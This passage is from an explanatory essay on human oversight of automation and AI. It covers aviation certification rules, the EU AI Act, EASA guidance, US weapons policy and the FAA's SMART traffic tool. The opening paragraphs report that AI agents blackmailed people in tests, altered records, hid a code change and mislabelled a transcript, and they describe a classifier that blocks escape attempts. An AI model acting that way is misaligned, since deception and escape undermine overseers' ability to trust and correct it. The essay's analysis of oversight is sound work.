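It is less clear how reliably good conduct carries over to new situations. Earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in some tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic says it has completely removed this behaviour from newer models. But later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf. Success on the original tests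 didn't mean that agents would behave well in new ones. Jack Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Training in judgement therefore seems worthwhile, but it doesn't yet let an operator reliably predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the Model Spec's new examples. In many of them, several principles support the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do when the principles conflict.

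Designers can set fixed rules for the few actions an operator most needs to predict, such as using a password, getting past a refusal or making a change nobody can undo. The model's judgement suits the rest, including how to leave things safe after a rule has stopped the work. The rules will be more dependable if something other than the model enforces them. Anthropic has built a classifier, a separate program that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

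Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the October report. The company already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how many new kinds of workaround the tools would miss. But unlike written reasoning, a block works even when the agent has given no sign of what it is about to do.

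## What do safety rules require of the machine and its operator?

In 2013 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued rule 25.1302, which requires airliner manufacturers to make their equipment compatible with its crew. Newer rules on AI and autonomous weapons have similar requirements, but they are less clear about how to prove that an operator can really control the machine.

### The rule for airliners

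Rule 25.1302, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way where its behaviour matters to the crew's work. The design must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely do everything the equipment requires of them, both with each system alone and with the whole cockpit working together. As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the errors they are likely to make. This requirement excludes clumsy manual flying, recklessness, malice and actions under threat. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses almost the same wording in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

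FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), an advisory document published with the US rule, explains that "predictable" means pilots should know enough about what a system will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely, but don't need to know all of its internal logic. Displays should help pilots answer three questions about an automated system: "What is it doing?", "What is it trying to do?" and "What is it going to do next?" Displays should also show the crew's own entries so that pilots can catch a wrong one.

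Some of the advice would have helped the crew at Nagoya. The FAA recommends that crews be able to disengage an autopilot mode the same way whichever mode the system is in, but the Nagoya crew had to change two other modes before they could select land mode. An automated system must also alert the crew when it nears its operating limit, but the stabiliser at Nagoya neared its limit without any warning to the crew.

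The requirements for predictability and intervention don't cover "automatic systems", which run with little or no human involvement, although other certification rules do. The FAA's examples are digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which reduce an aircraft's side-to-side swinging. Pilots would gain little from following every movement of a yaw damper, but an automatic system may need a great deal of their attention when it fails. MCAS on the 737 MAX also ran in the background without the pilots switching it on. If a manufacturer classed similar software as automatic, the requirements could fail to cover the system most likely to surprise the crew.

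### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The manufacturer first lists the features that pilots will interact with and the tasks each one involves. It then rates how novel and complex each feature is, and how closely it is connected to other systems. It uses this information to work out which requirements apply and proposes how to show the FAA that each one is met. The more novel, complex or connected the feature, the more rigorous the demonstration should be. The FAA's guidance describes five methods of demonstrating compliance.

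| Method | What the manufacturer provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with a system the FAA has already approved | Features that worked on separate aircraft may clash in one cockpit |
| Design description | Drawings, layouts or an explanation of the design philosophy | It usually needs support from another method |
| Calculation or analysis | For example, a geometric study of whether pilots can see the instruments | The FAA may ask for proof that the analysis is valid |
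| Evaluation | Trials in a mock-up, laboratory, simulator or aircraft | The equipment may differ from the final product, and FAA officials are usually absent |
| Test | Similar trials with equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present | Some failures and weather are too dangerous or difficult to produce in flight |

The FAA doesn't accept analysis as the only evidence for new ways of managing displays. The same reasoning applies to an autopilot mode that responds in a new way when the pilot pushes on the control wheel. A drawing can show that the mode's name will be visible, but not that a pilot who reads it will know what happens when she pushes, so the manufacturer should test the mode with pilots in a simulator.

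The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can propose other methods. Much depends on the scenarios and pilots they choose. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, left out the warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The rule's strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who can test whether the crew will cope.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends a similar duty beyond aviation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so the article could cover a system that tells an engineer in a grid control room to disconnect a line.

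The engineer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to notice when it malfunctions. For example, she might need to know that its forecasts are poor when a sensor is missing. She must be able to interpret its output correctly, which she can't do if a displayed "80%" might mean either the load on the line or the system's confidence. She must be free to disregard the advice, override it or reverse its effects. She also needs a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. On a power grid, stopping the AI halfway through a sequence of switching operations must not leave the network in a worse state than before.

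Article 14 also requires the system to help its overseer remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. This is the weakest of the requirements, because an engineer can know about over-reliance and still rely too much on the system in front of her. For example, a warning on the login screen might make her aware of the problem without improving her decisions.

Developers have to provide these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer who has an override button but would be disciplined for using it doesn't have the authority that the Act requires.

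Article 14 does not apply directly to much of the transport sector. Aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and cars have their own EU safety laws, and the EU must instead take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as power supply, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so organisations should go by the amended text of the Act rather than its original timetable.

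### European guidance on AI in aviation

EASA's 2024 guidance sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two parts, by how they share work and authority with people. The examples below apply these levels to an air traffic controller whose aircraft are in conflict.

| Level | Relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI supports the human's perception and analysis | It highlights two aircraft that may come too close |
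| 1B | The AI supports the human's decisions | It recommends a turn |
| 2A | The AI cooperates, doing tasks the human gives it | The controller tells it to resolve the conflict, and it sends the instruction |
| 2B | The AI collaborates towards a shared goal | It and the controller propose and adjust solutions together |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and the human can override it | It separates the aircraft while the controller supervises |
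| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and the human can't override it | It separates the aircraft without a controller |

The arrow on the controller's screen in the first section belongs at level 1B. EASA's levels are meant to determine what evidence a developer has to provide, unlike the older ten-step scale of automation. Level 2B also requires the controller and the AI to share an understanding of the situation and to communicate when they disagree, so the developer has to design how they interact as well as make the advice good.

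In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover how developers of assistance and teaming systems (levels 1 and 2) assure the quality of machine learning, design for human users, and assess ethical risks. EASA planned a second proposal to fit these general specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation. Leaving level 3 for later is sensible, since a specification for working with a human partner can't simply be reused for a system that nobody can override.

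### Operators of autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, number 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An operator might exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long to activate a weapon, and against what kind of target.

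This makes predictability more important, because she can decide well only if she can forecast what the weapon will do afterwards. The directive requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as anticipated against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

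The directive comes closer than Article 14 to making intent a technical requirement, because engineers can test whether a weapon stays within a set time and area. "Appropriate" judgement is much harder to test. An operator who activates a weapon for ten minutes over empty sea has a good idea of what it might attack. If she activates it for ten hours near a shipping lane, she makes the same formal decision but knows far less about its consequences.

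### The SMART air traffic tool

A dispute in the United States shows how these questions arise when a government introduces AI into a system already in use. On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using SMART, a tool for planning air traffic, around Washington's airports. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based platform that combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other data to predict where traffic will build up. It then recommends routes and departure times, mostly before the aircraft leave. If storms were likely to block a busy route in the afternoon, for example, SMART might recommend rerouting or delaying some flights.

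SMART is a planning tool, so it doesn't do the job of the controller's conflict aid. The FAA promised that controllers would remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. It also said staff review every recommendation (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose district is near the airports, objected that the FAA hadn't consulted or trained controllers. He later said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

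More than two dozen lawmakers were not reassured and asked for a pause in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They also warned that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked, and noted that the country already has too few controllers.

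Several of their questions would be useful for any system of this kind. They asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, and how much weight staff should give its recommendations. They also asked whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept or override, and whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it. The last question matters because the claim that staff review every recommendation could be true even if the person who handles the resulting traffic has no say.

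The letter also cited a memorandum from the White House budget office that classifies AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact". Agencies using such AI must test it before deployment, obtain an independent review of its likely effects and train its operators sufficiently. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in this category and requested written reasons if it had not. An agency could argue that a planning tool doesn't control traffic, so how far these requirements apply may depend on how the agency describes the tool.

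The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide deployment, but the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the country's en-route control centres on 10 November, 50 days after launch. By then the FAA had used SMART's advice to reroute 180 flights. The changes shortened those flights by an average of 10 minutes and saved an average of almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to FAA figures reported by Ryan (2026) in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

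These savings total about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons, or fewer than four flights a day. They suggest that the tool can produce useful advice, but they don't measure safety. They don't show how many recommendations staff rejected, whether the rejected ones were bad, or whether staff accepted any they should have refused. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again to complain that they had received no substantive proof of validation. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. If those reports are true, they concern safety as well as employment, because operators who are afraid to object to a tool can't be relied on to stop its mistakes.

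The FAA's strongest argument is that SMART is separate from the systems controllers use to direct aircraft. It cited this separation when it ruled out SMART as a contributor to a telecommunications failure that stopped flights nationwide on 13 November. A bad recommendation wouldn't by itself put two aircraft on a collision course, but it could send too many aircraft into one controller's airspace, leaving the controller less time to keep each one separated. The FAA should test how SMART's plans affect both the staff who approve them and the controllers who handle the resulting traffic.

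### Oversight on paper

A person can satisfy a rule that requires human oversight without having a real chance to exercise that oversight. Suppose a traffic manager has to review 60 recommendations an hour, one of which is seriously wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. She can properly check only 20. If she picks them at random, she has a one-in-three chance of checking the bad one. The records will still show that a human approved all 60, and if the bad one causes an accident, the organisation can point to her approval.

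More time wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people who monitor a reliable machine gradually lose track of what it is doing. Such a rule can even make things worse if it leads a regulator to accept a less reliable machine, assuming that the operator will catch its errors.

Rules can instead require tests of the human and machine together. Rule 25.1302 is a model because the manufacturer has to show what trained crews can do with the actual equipment. For a tool like SMART, ordinary staff could handle realistic traffic in a simulator at their normal pace. Testers could mix in a few bad recommendations, similar to the improper requests suggested earlier for users of Claude Code. They could also check whether staff use the override and stop functions in time.

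Such tests need a pass mark and enough participants. In the invented example from the section on automation, a new system was safer than the old one only if operators recovered from more than 90% of its failures. If the true rate were exactly 90%, 29 operators tested once each would all succeed about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05), so 29 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence that the rate is higher than 90%. Equally good evidence that it is higher than 99% would take about 300 successes in a row. A regulator that can't require that much simulator time shouldn't assume that operators recover from 99% of failures.

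Participants in a test also expect something to go wrong, and a few days in a simulator can't show how alert they will be after a year of good advice. Organisations would need to keep testing their staff in service and repeat the tests after major updates. Airport security services already do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. If operators miss too many of the errors, the organisation should have to slow the flow of recommendations, redesign the display or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on them.
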